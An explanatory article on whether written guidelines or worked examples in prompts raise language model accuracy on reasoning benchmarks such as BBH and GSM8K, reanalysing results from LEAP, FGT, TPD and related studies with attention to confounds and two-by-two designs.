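# Do written guidelines or worked examples in a prompt improve language model reasoning?

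## The question and the parts of a prompt

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People steer it with a prompt, the text it receives before it starts to write. A prompt can give general rules for doing a task or show solved examples. Researchers have tried both on problems that take several steps, such as school arithmetic, logic puzzles and date calculations, often in the same prompt. If accuracy then goes up, they can't tell from that result alone whether the rules or the examples caused the improvement.

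The question matters partly for practical reasons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we only use guideline instead of shot in prompt?* that solved examples make prompts longer, and that someone has to decide which ones to include, how many, and how to lay out their steps. A few examples can also miss whole types of question, while a rule often fits on one line. The question also affects how to interpret the reasons a model gives, because steps that come from applying a rule mean something different from steps that appear because the prompt asked for them.

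Most of the early experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. Developers have since trained many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, so some of the gains found in those experiments may no longer occur.

### One task under four prompts

Many of the experiments use BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 varied reasoning tasks, or 27 counting variants separately. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor, calls BBH a de facto standard for measuring general reasoning, though BBH problems typically need only a few steps. The other common test set is GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems.

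One BBH task is to evaluate a logical expression. *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) includes the example `not not (False and not False)`. Inside the brackets, "not False" is True, and "False and True" is False. The two "not"s outside the brackets cancel out, so the answer is False. Here is the same question under four prompts.

| Prompt | Text the model receives |
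|---|---|
| Question only | Evaluate this expression: not not (False and not False). |
| Guideline only | Double negation cancels out. Evaluate this expression: not not (False and not False). |
| Worked example only | Sample expression: not not (True and False). Inside the brackets, True and False gives False. The inner "not" turns False into True. The outer "not" turns True into False. The answer is False. Evaluate this expression: not not (False and not False). |
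| Both | Double negation cancels out. Sample expression: not not (True and False). Inside the brackets, True and False gives False. The inner "not" turns False into True. The outer "not" turns True into False. The answer is False. Evaluate this expression: not not (False and not False). |

Real prompts usually have between three and eight examples, but the parts are the same. An *instruction* is any text that says what to do, such as "Evaluate this expression", which appears in all four prompts. A *guideline* is an instruction that states task knowledge or a method as a general rule, like the line about double negation. An *exemplar* is a sample question with its answer, and a *worked example* is an exemplar that also shows the steps in between.

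Papers use different names for the parts of a prompt. Chen and colleagues call an example a "shot", and Zhang and colleagues call a guideline a "principle". *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey that tries to standardize the vocabulary, calls the core request a "directive". *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2023) divides the material around the question into "demonstrations" and "textual instructions" and requires at least one of them. "Textual instructions" can include both a rule of logic and a bare request to go slowly, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating those as the same thing.

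### Where the two methods came from

Worked examples came before written guidelines. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combined two older ideas. Earlier researchers had trained models to write out steps in ordinary language before an answer, which required a large and expensive set of written solutions. Others had found that a model could learn a task from a few question-and-answer pairs in its prompt, without further training, though this worked poorly on problems that needed reasoning. Wei and colleagues added the steps to these pairs, so that each example contained a question, steps and an answer.

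In their best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. The steps show that the two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. When a new question follows such examples, the model writes its own steps before answering. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them on four of their five arithmetic test sets. The method is now called *few-shot chain of thought*. A "shot" is an example, and the "chain of thought" is the series of steps.

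In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the examples from the prompt. For every task, they put the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", after the question and let the model continue from there. This method is *zero-shot chain of thought*. They also introduced the label "few-shot" for the older method to distinguish the two.

Neither method needs a guideline. "Let's think step by step" is an instruction, but it contains nothing specific to the question. Guidelines came from other methods. One of these, Zhang and colleagues' LEAP, has the model make mistakes on the sample questions, draws general principles from those mistakes, and adds the principles to the prompt with the original worked examples. Chen and colleagues, whose rival method (FGT) uses guidelines alone, objected that it was unclear whether LEAP's performance depended more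 on the common rules or the solution steps.

### Four ways a prompt can raise accuracy

A prompt might *supply task knowledge*. For example, the rule that double negation cancels out guards against the error that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, made on the expression above when it turned "not not False" into "not not True". "Supply" may be too strong a word, since the model was trained on a large part of the internet, which surely included double negation. Schulhoff and colleagues make this point about "learning" from a prompt in general, because the text may only specify which task the user wants, and the skill may already be in the training data. A guideline could then work as a reminder. The difference hardly matters for accuracy, but it does matter for any claim that the prompt taught the model something.

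A prompt can also *show a procedure to copy*. The worked example in the table clears the brackets and then applies each "not" in turn, from the inside outwards. A model that imitates this layout will reach the right answer without needing a general law of negation, which the example never states. The parts of a prompt match these routes only loosely, though, because a guideline can describe a procedure ("clear the brackets first") and a worked example can supply a fact that the model lacked.

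The *trigger effect* is a gain that arises because the prompt makes the model write out steps, whatever instructions it contains for solving the task. A model that answers at once has to evaluate the whole expression in a single word. If it writes steps, each one becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, and, as Wei and colleagues note, a harder problem can get more computation. "Let's think step by step" is almost purely a trigger. Worked examples also act as triggers, because the model imitates their length and shape. Chen and colleagues' guideline prompt includes a trigger, "Please give the process, not only the answer", so a gain from that prompt could come from either the trigger or the guidelines.

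The *format effect* is a change in score caused by the form of a model's answer, not by its reasoning. A program usually does the marking, so a model can solve a problem and still lose the mark if the program can't find the answer in its text. The program that Kojima and colleagues used for arithmetic took the first number in the reply, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. To get answers the program could read, they prompted the model a second time with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Few-shot prompts don't need this second prompt because every example already ends in the right form. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing should get about half right, Kojima and colleagues' plain zero-shot score rose from 12.7% to 54.3% when they changed only the phrase that asks for the answer.

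Guidelines can also work through format. One of the principles that LEAP produced for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, is an instruction to end the response with "So the answer is" and the answer. Other guidelines contain no knowledge about the task. GPT-4's condensed list for the logical expressions has advice to be clear and concise, consider user feedback and keep improving, but contains nothing about negation. A researcher who finds that "guidelines" helped therefore has to read them before deciding how they helped.

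### The two-by-two comparison

The standard way to separate the effects of two ingredients is to test every combination of them, which here means running the same model on the same questions with each of the four prompts in the table above. The resulting accuracies are Q (question only), G (guideline only), E (worked examples only) and B (both). The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

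| | No worked examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| No guideline | Q = 60% | E = 80% |
| Guideline | G = 75% | B = 82% |

The *main effect* of an ingredient is the average change when one adds it, taken over both settings of the other ingredient:

- Guidelines: ½[(G − Q) + (B − E)] = ½(15 + 2) = 8.5 points.
- Worked examples: ½[(E − Q) + (B − G)] = ½(20 + 7) = 13.5 points.

The *interaction* measures how much the benefit of one ingredient depends on whether the other is present. It is (B − E) − (G − Q), which is 2 − 15 = −13 points in this example. A negative value means that the benefits overlap. The guideline adds 15 points on its own but only 2 when the prompt already has worked examples. A value of zero would mean that the two gains add up, and a positive value would mean that each ingredient increases the other's benefit, as might happen if a model could not apply a rule without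 an example of its use.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, put the same logic into an equation that can take more than two ingredients. They code each part of a prompt as 1 when present and 0 when absent, with the bare question as the baseline. For two parts this gives

accuracy = b₀ + b₁·(guideline) + b₂·(examples) + b₃·(guideline × examples).

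With the invented numbers, b₀ is 60, b₁ is 15, b₂ is 20 and b₃ is −13. In this version b₁ is the effect of the guideline when there are no examples, which is larger than its main effect of 8.5. Two papers can report different "effects of guidelines" from identical data simply because one reports b₁ and the other reports the main effect.

Missing cells are a problem because the equation has four unknowns, and three accuracies cannot determine them all. Suppose a study runs only Q, G and E. B would be 95% if the gains added up, but it could just as easily be 82%, or fall below 80% because the extra text gets in the way. The other three accuracies are consistent with all of these results. Running only two cells leaves even more undetermined, and two such studies can measure correctly yet reach opposite conclusions. One that compares only E with B finds that guidelines add 2 points and may conclude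 that they are nearly useless, while another that compares only Q with G finds that they add 15 and recommends them to everyone. Comparing only G with E shows that examples do better by 5 points, but not whether a prompt should contain both.

These gaps are common. LEAP's main comparison uses worked examples in both conditions, so it tests E against B, although the appendices add runs without examples. Chen and colleagues never tested their own guidelines together with worked examples. They ran the other three conditions themselves, but for this one they quoted LEAP's published scores, which used different guidelines.

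Even a full grid needs enough questions. Most BBH tasks have 250. At 80% accuracy, chance alone gives each cell a standard error of about 2.5 points. The interaction combines all four cells, so its standard error is about 5 points if the errors are independent, and an interaction of 6 or 7 points on a single task could easily be noise. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces this error, since a hard question tends to lower all four scores together. Ceilings can also distort the interaction. If worked examples already bring a model to 98%, a guideline can add at most 2 points, and the interaction will look negative however good the guideline is.

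A grid's results also apply only to the model, the task and the particular texts tested. *TCARD* (2026), a paper on experimental design, treats prompt techniques as on/off switches to screen and stresses that the effect of each depends on the task and the model. The number of combinations grows quickly as switches are added. Fifteen switches allow 32,768 combinations, so the paper's case study considers only prompts with exactly three switched on, and uses only 21 evaluation runs. Lauziere and colleagues tested a full grid, with eight options for the instruction and ten examples that could each be included or left out. This required 8,192 prompts for a single problem, the sum 3 + 2.

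The four prompts should also contain the same request for steps and the same answer format, so that they differ only in their guidelines and worked examples. If the worked examples end in "The answer is" and the question-only prompt doesn't specify a format, the examples may raise the score by making answers easier for the marking program to read, even if the reasoning is no better. If only the guideline prompt asks for steps, the effect of that request will be mistaken for an effect of the guidelines.

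The content of guidelines and examples is the hardest thing to keep separate. The worked example that Chen and colleagues print for the expression "not ((not not True))" includes a guideline in its first step, that the two "not"s cancel each other out. Repeating this guideline at the top of the prompt would probably change little, and it would look weak in the grid only because the examples-only prompt already contained it.

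## Direct comparisons of written guidelines and worked examples

Two methods from 2024 come closest to testing guidelines and worked examples against each other. LEAP adds written guidelines to the worked examples, while FGT uses guidelines alone. A language model writes the guidelines in both methods after looking at questions with known answers, so neither method tests guidelines chosen by a human expert.

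The scores below come from an earlier generation of models. LEAP and FGT ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and others from 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length on their own. On newer models, fixed worked examples written by people do worse than prompts with no examples, according to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026).

### How LEAP finds its principles

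LEAP starts from the solved examples, usually three, that the prompt would contain anyway. The model tries each question 15 times without seeing the solution, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. It is prompted only to think step by step. A program then compares each final answer with the known one and keeps the wrong attempts.

Next, the model receives each wrong attempt with the correct solution, along with a prompt to explain the error and state a general insight for future questions. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model answered 2 when asked for the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3, which is −2. The principle it then wrote includes the definition of a logarithm.

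Zhang and colleagues call the collected insights *low-level* principles. The model then condenses them into about five bullet points, the *high-level* principles. One of the two lists goes at the top of the prompt, above the same solved examples, and stays there for every test question. The whole process takes about 34 model calls per task, compared with thousands for some automatic prompt search methods.

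The design rules out extra data or a more capable teacher model as the reason for any gain in accuracy. The same model makes the mistakes, writes the principles and answers the test questions, and it uses the same labelled examples with and without the principles.

### The four cells

LEAP's appendices include runs without examples, which complete the two-by-two comparison of prompts with and without guidelines and examples. The prompt with neither still asks the model to think step by step, so all four prompts lead it to write out steps. This removes most of the effect of triggering step-by-step reasoning from the comparison.

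These are GPT-4's scores on HotpotQA, the set of questions that require combining several facts, with the low-level principles.

| | No worked examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 27.80% | 36.35% |
| Principles | 31.20% | 39.30% |

Principles add 3.40 points when the prompt has no worked examples and 2.95 when it does, a main effect of about 3.2. Worked examples add 8.55 points without principles and 8.10 with them, a main effect of about 8.3, which is more than twice that of the principles. The two gains are nearly additive, with an interaction of 2.95 − 3.40 = −0.45 points, or +0.20 with the high-level principles.

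Every HotpotQA score is a multiple of 0.05 points, as it would be with 2,000 questions. If there were 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1 point for the main effect of the principles and about 2 points for the interaction. The gain from principles is therefore probably real, but the scores can't rule out a modest interaction in either direction.

Part of each gain could come from answer format rather than better reasoning. HotpotQA answers are usually short names or phrases, and a marking program has to match them to a reference answer. Worked examples show how short the answer should be, and one of the HotpotQA principles specifies how the response should end. Format effects can be large. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce contrastive chain of thought, which shows wrong reasoning alongside correct reasoning, better code for extracting answers changed GSM8K scores by more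 than 10 points.

The clean pattern is also specific to GPT-4 on HotpotQA. The next table shows the same four conditions for other models and for GSM8K, again with low-level principles. Q is the prompt without principles or worked examples, G adds only principles, E adds only worked examples, and B adds both.

| Model and test | Q | G | E | B | Gain from principles alone | Gain from principles with examples | Interaction |
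|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 27.80 | 31.20 | 36.35 | 39.30 | +3.40 | +2.95 | −0.45 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, HotpotQA | 12.55 | 6.65 | 29.10 | 32.60 | −5.90 | +3.50 | +9.40 |
| Gemini Pro, HotpotQA | 19.75 | 3.30 | 28.25 | 23.70 | −16.45 | −4.55 | +11.90 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 93.2 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 94.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 76.9 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 77.4 | −2.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
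| Claude 2.1, GSM8K | 75.4 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 82.7 | +1.3 | −1.6 | −2.9 |

Gemini Pro, a Google model, loses five sixths of its correct HotpotQA answers when it gets principles without examples, and its accuracy falls even lower, to 2.45%, with the high-level list. Zhang and colleagues inspected the low-level principles and thought them correct and useful, but too wordy, too similar to each other and too closely tied to the questions they came from. Those flaws might explain why the principles didn't help, but they hardly explain a fall to 3%, since a model given even poor advice about reasoning should still answer many easy questions correctly. A change in the form of the answers seems a more likely cause. Adding worked examples restored most of the lost accuracy, as it would if the long list had led Gemini Pro to reply in a way that the marking program couldn't match.

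The GPT-3.5-turbo results raise the same issue in a milder form. Principles nearly halved the model's HotpotQA score when used alone but added 3.5 points when followed by examples. This positive interaction could mean that a model needs an example before it can apply a rule, or merely that the examples fixed the answer format. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

GPT-4's four scores on GSM8K are within one point of each other, and with 1,319 questions, each has a standard error of about 0.7 points. GPT-4 could already solve most of these problems, so neither the principles nor the worked examples could raise its score much. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had more room to improve and gained 8.9 points from worked examples alone, while the principles changed its score little.

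The principles helped GPT-4 more on DROP, a test of reading passages and doing arithmetic on their contents. Adding low-level principles to a prompt with worked examples raised GPT-4's score from 72.05% to 79.55%. The later GPT-4-turbo barely improved, scoring 83.40% without the principles and 83.60% with them.

To test whether weak principles explained some of the failures, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, either principles it had written itself or principles written by GPT-4. With worked examples alone, the model scored 52.5% on GSM8K and 16.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. All eight runs with principles scored lower, by 1.5 to 5.5 points. The best GSM8K run with GPT-4's principles scored 51.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that open models in 2023 could write useful principles but did not follow them.

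### All 27 tasks, including the ones in the appendix

On BBH, Zhang and colleagues report that at least one of LEAP's two lists of principles beat plain worked examples in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model. Those combinations cover only 14 tasks, which they picked because the differences there were "the most meaningful". On the remaining 13 tasks, which are in an appendix, the same count gives 10 wins, 12 ties and 17 losses out of 39. This way of counting also favors LEAP, because a win by either list counts as a win.

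Averaging over all 27 tasks removes the selection:

| | Worked examples only | With low-level principles | With high-level principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.8% | 71.9% | 72.3% |

So across BBH the principles added 0.1 to 0.3 points for GPT-4 and cost GPT-3.5-turbo 0.5 to 0.8.

Another appendix table counts the answers that changed. Zhang and colleagues don't name the model, but the accuracies before the change match GPT-3.5-turbo. Summed over the 27 tasks, the principles turned 303 wrong answers into right ones and 345 right answers into wrong ones, out of 6,511. (One row must contain an error. It lists all 250 questions on Dyck languages, a task about closing brackets in the right order, as correct both times, though GPT-3.5-turbo got only about 36% of them right.)

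About one answer in ten switched between right and wrong, for a net loss of 42 correct answers. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur roughly one time in ten, so the counts are consistent with the principles changing many answers without affecting accuracy overall. The net result varies by task. On temporal sequences, which ask when someone could have visited a place, the principles corrected 31 wrong answers and turned 10 right answers wrong. On "ruin names", where the model picks the funniest edit of a name, they corrected 14 and turned 38 wrong.

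Almost any added text might change some answers in this way. A control prompt with equally long but irrelevant advice would show how much of the change depends on the principles' content. Zhang and colleagues also print individual answers that improved, but good examples are easy to find with 303 to choose from.

### FGT: guidelines without examples

LEAP leaves open whether better principles could replace worked examples altogether, even if principles add little when combined with them. Chen and colleagues built FGT to test this, again on BBH and with GPT-4.

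They randomly set aside 25% of each task's questions to learn from (about 62 for a task with 250 questions) and tested on the rest. GPT-4 first answers the questions set aside for learning. A "feedback agent", a language model with its own instructions, checks each answer against the correct one and analyses what went right or wrong. A "guideline agent" then turns this feedback into general rules for the task. Unlike LEAP, FGT draws rules from correct answers as well as mistakes.

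That leaves about 62 lists of guidelines, many of them repetitive. A third agent merges them in groups of five, reducing the 62 lists to 13, then 3, then 1. The final prompt contains a one-sentence description of the task, the sentence asking for the process, and the merged guidelines, but no solved questions.

Average accuracy over the 27 tasks came out as follows.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
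| Question only | 69.7% |
| Three exemplars without steps | 70.2% |
| All the training questions with answers, without steps | 72.4% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 80.1% |
| Three worked examples | 87.9% |
| LEAP's high-level principles and three worked examples (scores copied from LEAP) | 88.5% |
| FGT's guidelines | 91.2% |

Exemplars without steps barely help, even when the prompt includes about 60 of them. This is unsurprising on tasks where the only difficulty is working through the steps, such as tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. With seven objects, GPT-4 scored 39.5% when it answered immediately, 32.6% when it first saw all the training answers without steps, and 98.9% when the prompt asked it to think step by step. It reached 100% with either worked examples or guidelines. Comparing guidelines with exemplars that lack steps therefore mostly measures the benefit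 of getting the model to reason step by step, rather than the benefit of the guidelines themselves.

### The sentence asking for the process

To check for the trigger effect, Chen and colleagues removed the sentence "Please give the process, not only the answer" and kept the guidelines. They observed that GPT-4 then tended to answer directly. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 81.0% on the mathematical tasks, from 93.9% to 89.7% on the logical ones, and from 88.1% to 87.2% on those that depend on understanding context.

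The three groups contain 10, 12 and 5 tasks, so the guidelines without the sentence average about 86.0% over all 27, below the 87.9% for worked examples. FGT's lead therefore depends on that sentence, which contains no knowledge about any task. Including it isn't an unfair advantage, since worked examples also make a model write steps.

If we treat "Let's think step by step" as a substitute for the process sentence, these scores form a second grid, with guidelines on one axis and a request for steps on the other.

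| | No request for steps | Request for steps |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Guidelines | 86.0% | 91.2% |

Guidelines alone add 16.3 points, and the request alone adds 10.4. Together they add 21.5 points, which is 5.2 less than the sum of their separate gains, so the two gains overlap.

The overlap probably arises because some of the guidelines led GPT-4 to write out steps. When it answered at once, GPT-4 averaged only 37% on the 3 of the 12 logical tasks that involve swapping objects. Without the process sentence, the logical tasks averaged 89.7%. Even if GPT-4 scored 100% on the other nine, it must have averaged at least about 59% on the swapping tasks, and realistically far more. A guideline that tells a model to update every position after each swap would explain the increase, because a model can hardly follow it without writing the positions down.

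The 11.1-point gain over zero-shot chain of thought is therefore a better measure of how much the guidelines' content helped, though some of that gain may also come from answer format. On counting objects in a short list, GPT-4 scored 67.9% when it answered at once, 57.7% when it thought step by step, and 98.9% with guidelines. GPT-4 could track seven swapped objects almost perfectly, so it should not have needed much advice on counting. The low scores may partly reflect answers that the marking program failed to read.

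### Where guidelines lost, and whether they really won

Guidelines scored higher than worked examples on 16 of the 27 tasks, the same on 4 and lower on 7. Of those seven, two were lower by half a point and one by about a point. The four clearer losses are below.

| Task | Worked examples | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Snarks (picking the sarcastic sentence) | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Word sorting | 82.8% | 72.2% |
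| Web of lies (who tells the truth) | 100% | 91.4% |
| Navigate (do these moves lead back to the start?) | 96.7% | 92.5% |

Three of these tasks require a fixed routine that a worked example can show in full: sorting letter by letter, following a chain of speakers, and keeping track of a position. The guidelines also did no better than the plain question on snarks (79.7%) and little better on word sorting (71.1%).

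Three tasks account for about three quarters of the difference between the two averages. On logical deduction with seven objects, GPT-4 scored 86.6% with guidelines and 55.6% with worked examples. The scores were 70.5% and 51.8% on recognising geometric shapes from drawing commands, and 97.3% and 80.7% on working out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 scored 66.8% on logical deduction when given only the question, so the worked examples made it worse, and part of FGT's advantage on that task came from leaving them out.

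Chen and colleagues conclude from their results that guidelines are effective, and on GPT-4 they clearly were. The stronger claim, that written guidelines are better than worked examples, has several problems. The most serious is that FGT's guidelines drew on about 62 labelled questions per task, while the worked examples and LEAP each used three. More questions reveal more of what a task requires, including conventions that can't be worked out by reasoning. Whether a pronoun counts as "ambiguous", for example, depends partly on how the people who labelled the questions used the word, which is much easier to infer from dozens of labelled cases than from three.

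The prompt with all the training answers used the same questions but showed no steps, so it doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from the trigger effect. A fair control would have included worked solutions to all 62 questions, or the three most useful worked examples out of the 62.

The comparison with LEAP is weaker still, because its copied scores come from a different set-up. Zhang and colleagues had tested on whole tasks at a temperature of zero, which makes answers close to repeatable, while Chen and colleagues tested on three quarters of each task at 0.7. The papers' scores for plain worked examples, which ought to be similar, differ widely on some tasks:

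| GPT-4 with worked examples | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck languages | 56.8% | 78.6% |
| Word sorting | 94.4% | 82.8% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 93.2% | 83.9% |
| Average of 27 tasks | 88.4% | 87.9% |

Two runs of supposedly the same condition differ by 9 to 22 points, which is more than most of the effects under study. On Dyck languages, Chen and colleagues' table puts LEAP at 54.0% and worked examples at 78.6%, a difference of about 25 points, but in Zhang and colleagues' own runs the principles lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. The averages instead overstate LEAP's benefit. LEAP appears to gain 0.6 points over worked examples in the FGT paper, but it gains 0.1 against its own baseline.

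The comparison lacks a prompt that combines FGT's guidelines with worked examples, which would be the most useful condition. Guidelines did badly on word sorting and web of lies, while examples did badly on logical deduction. A combined prompt might have kept the strengths of each, but it might also have kept the examples that were lowering GPT-4's performance.

### The same lesson as a rule or as an example

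Principles can influence a prompt without appearing in it. In *TPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 taught the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 wrote a general method and a few solved examples for each type of problem, and GPT-3.5-turbo used them on practice questions. GPT-4 then summarized GPT-3.5-turbo's errors as a list of principles, adding a new one only when the list didn't already cover an error. Human reviewers deleted any principles that were wrong or confusing.

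Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using this list on five arithmetic tasks, in which the student wrote short programs and a computer ran them. The first was to paste the principles into the prompt. The second was to have the student answer, criticise its answer using the principles and revise it. The third was to use the principles to choose worked examples for the prompt. GPT-4 counted how many principles each of the student's errors violated, then wrote correct solutions to the questions where the errors violated the most principles, and these solutions served as the examples.

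| Use of the principles | Date understanding | Navigate | GSM8K | Matrix shapes | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three worked examples) | 68.5 | 81.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Pasted into the prompt | 71.5 | 83.5 | 74.8 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| Criticise and revise | 61.5 | 74.5 | 71.4 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Choosing new examples | 76.5 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 93.5 | 82.9 | 85.2 |

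Pasting the principles into the prompt raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average, while using them to choose examples raised it by 6.8. Date understanding, navigate and matrix shapes had only 200 test questions each, so the gains from pasting amount to between four and six questions per task and could easily be chance. The 16-point gain on navigate from choosing examples is too large to be easily explained by chance.

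The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the new examples. The winning prompt also kept the earlier examples, which made it longer, and included GPT-4's written method, which GPT-4 had revised using the principles. But a further test suggests that the new examples helped. On date understanding and matrix shapes, Wang and colleagues began with the revised method and added the chosen examples one at a time. The first example brought the largest improvement.

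Their other ablations support including both parts. Accuracy fell when they removed the examples from the problem-solving instructions, and it fell on three datasets when they removed the description of the method. On symbol manipulation tasks, a method with examples from GPT-4 scored higher than three ordinary worked examples at following coin flips (100% against 80.6%) and joining the last letters of words (89.7% against 82.9%), but lower at tracking swapped objects (65.8% against 74.8%). Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's examples for that last task were worse than the human-written ones.

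Wang and colleagues suggest that the pasted list did so little because the principles were too abstract for the student to use and because models lose track of information in long prompts. On GSM8K and SVAMP, both sets of arithmetic word problems, no use of the principles raised the score by even one point. The reason there seems to be different, as the student's errors were misunderstandings too varied for a few general rules to cover.

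### Mistakes with and without corrections

LEAP rests on the assumption that a model learns more from a mistake when the prompt spells out the lesson. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested the assumption directly. Their prompts contained eight examples, in one of three forms:

- *Ordinary worked examples* give a question and a correct step-by-step answer.
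- *Explicit* examples give the question, a wrong answer, a written correction that identifies the error, and the correct answer.
- *Implicit* examples give the question, the wrong answer and the correct answer, with no correction.

The wrong answers were real errors by weaker models, and GPT-4 wrote the corrections. The explicit and implicit prompts differ only in the corrections, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons. But it doesn't strictly test guidelines, because each correction explains one wrong answer rather than stating a rule for the whole task.

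The study tested seven models, including Llama 3 70B and several versions of Cohere's Command R. They are newer than those tested in LEAP but predate reasoning models. On four sets of mathematics problems, each model solved new questions, corrected wrong answers and judged whether an answer was right. On the one set with suitable labels, each model also judged individual steps.

Implicit examples beat explicit ones in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task, and beat ordinary worked examples in 85%. The average gains were smaller than one might expect from those percentages.

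| Task | Implicit over ordinary worked examples | Implicit over explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a new question | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Correcting a wrong answer | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Judging an answer | +5.6 | +6.2 |

The first two rows are in points of accuracy. The last uses the F1 score, a measure that balances false alarms against missed errors.

Solving new questions is the task closest to the other experiments, and there the advantage over ordinary worked examples is small and uneven. Two versions of Command R+ gained more than 10 points each on GSM8K, and these two results make up nearly half of the total gain across all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The original Command R got worse on three of the four datasets. Explicit examples, which add the written corrections, did slightly worse on average than ordinary worked examples at solving new questions.

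Implicit prompts are longer than ordinary ones because each example also includes a wrong answer. Alazraki and colleagues therefore raised the number of ordinary examples from eight to fourteen, which made the prompts about equally long. Implicit prompts with eight examples still did better in more than 80% of cases, so length alone does not explain the result.

Alazraki and colleagues then asked whether models could work out the missing corrections for themselves. Four annotators rated 300 explanations that models had written while judging GSM8K answers, 100 from each kind of prompt, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation. The scale was 0 for poor, 1 for fair and 2 for good. Explanations from explicit prompts averaged 1.01, from implicit prompts 0.98 and from ordinary worked examples 0.68. Alazraki and colleagues describe the first two sets as high-quality, which overstates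 an average of "fair". By these ratings, eight written corrections made almost no difference to how well a model explained an error once it had seen wrong and right answers side by side.

In the published version, *No Need for Explanations* (2025), Alazraki and colleagues argue that written corrections constrain a model too much, and report signs that models overfit to them. A model that has read eight explanations of specific errors may look for the same errors in the next problem, where they don't occur. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticized Gemini Pro's principles as too specific to the questions they came from.

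### When the rule contains something the model doesn't know

Most of the rules in these experiments restate what a capable model has probably already learned, such as the definition of a logarithm or the need to track quantities separately. Rules do much better when they contain information the model lacks or cannot guess. For example, in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), language models had to match patients to the right scenario in a clinical guideline. Adding the guideline's rules for when each scenario applies raised exact agreement from 38.3% to 59.5%.

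The experiment then added step-by-step reasoning, worked examples, a vote over several answers and other techniques to that prompt. None of them brought a consistent improvement. A conventional program that applies the rules mechanically reached 79.9%, and the best language-model setup scored 20.4 points lower, the same as with the rules alone. Because the worked examples were added only after the rules, the result doesn't show how well examples would have worked without them. However, a handful of solved cases could hardly have covered every scenario in the guideline, which gives written rules an advantage on a task like this one.

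## Experiments that corrupt the worked steps

If a model learns how to reason from the steps in a worked example, wrong steps should make it reason badly. Several groups have tested this by corrupting the steps in controlled ways and measuring how far accuracy fell. This is a form of *ablation*, which means removing or corrupting one part of a system to see how much that part contributes.

Nearly all of these experiments also ran on models from 2022 to early 2024, so current models may behave differently.

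### Equations, dots and late reasoning

Wei and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in the paper that introduced few-shot chain of thought. They wanted to know whether something simpler than full written steps would bring the same gain, so they tried three substitutes:

- *Equation only*: each example gives an equation and then the answer, with no explanation in words.
- *Dots only*: each example has a row of dots before the answer, as many as the equation has characters. The model then writes extra text, which gives it extra computation, but the text has no content.
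- *Reasoning after the answer*: each example has the full steps, but they follow the answer, so the model has to commit to an answer before it writes any steps.

These are the scores of LaMDA 137B, a Google model, on GSM8K and on two sets of easier word problems.

| What the examples contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% |
| Full steps, then the answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% |
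| Equation only | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% |
| Dots only | 6.4% | 28.0% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then full steps | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% |

The last row is the most informative about what worked examples teach. Its prompts contain the same solutions as the successful ones, so the model had access to any knowledge in the steps, yet accuracy hardly changed. LaMDA benefited from writing steps before its own answer, and reading solutions did little by itself.

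That fits the trigger effect, but the dots show that extra length alone isn't enough. The dots are a weak test on GSM8K, because they were only as long as an equation, and equations didn't help there either. MAWPS is a fairer test, because equations raised the score there by 6.9 points, while dots of the same length lowered it by 1.9.

According to Wei and colleagues, equations alone failed on GSM8K because the model had to translate a whole story into symbols at once. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6", which takes a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. The expression happens to equal 9, the correct total, but LaMDA miscalculated it. With full steps, LaMDA worked out the second score separately and reached 9.

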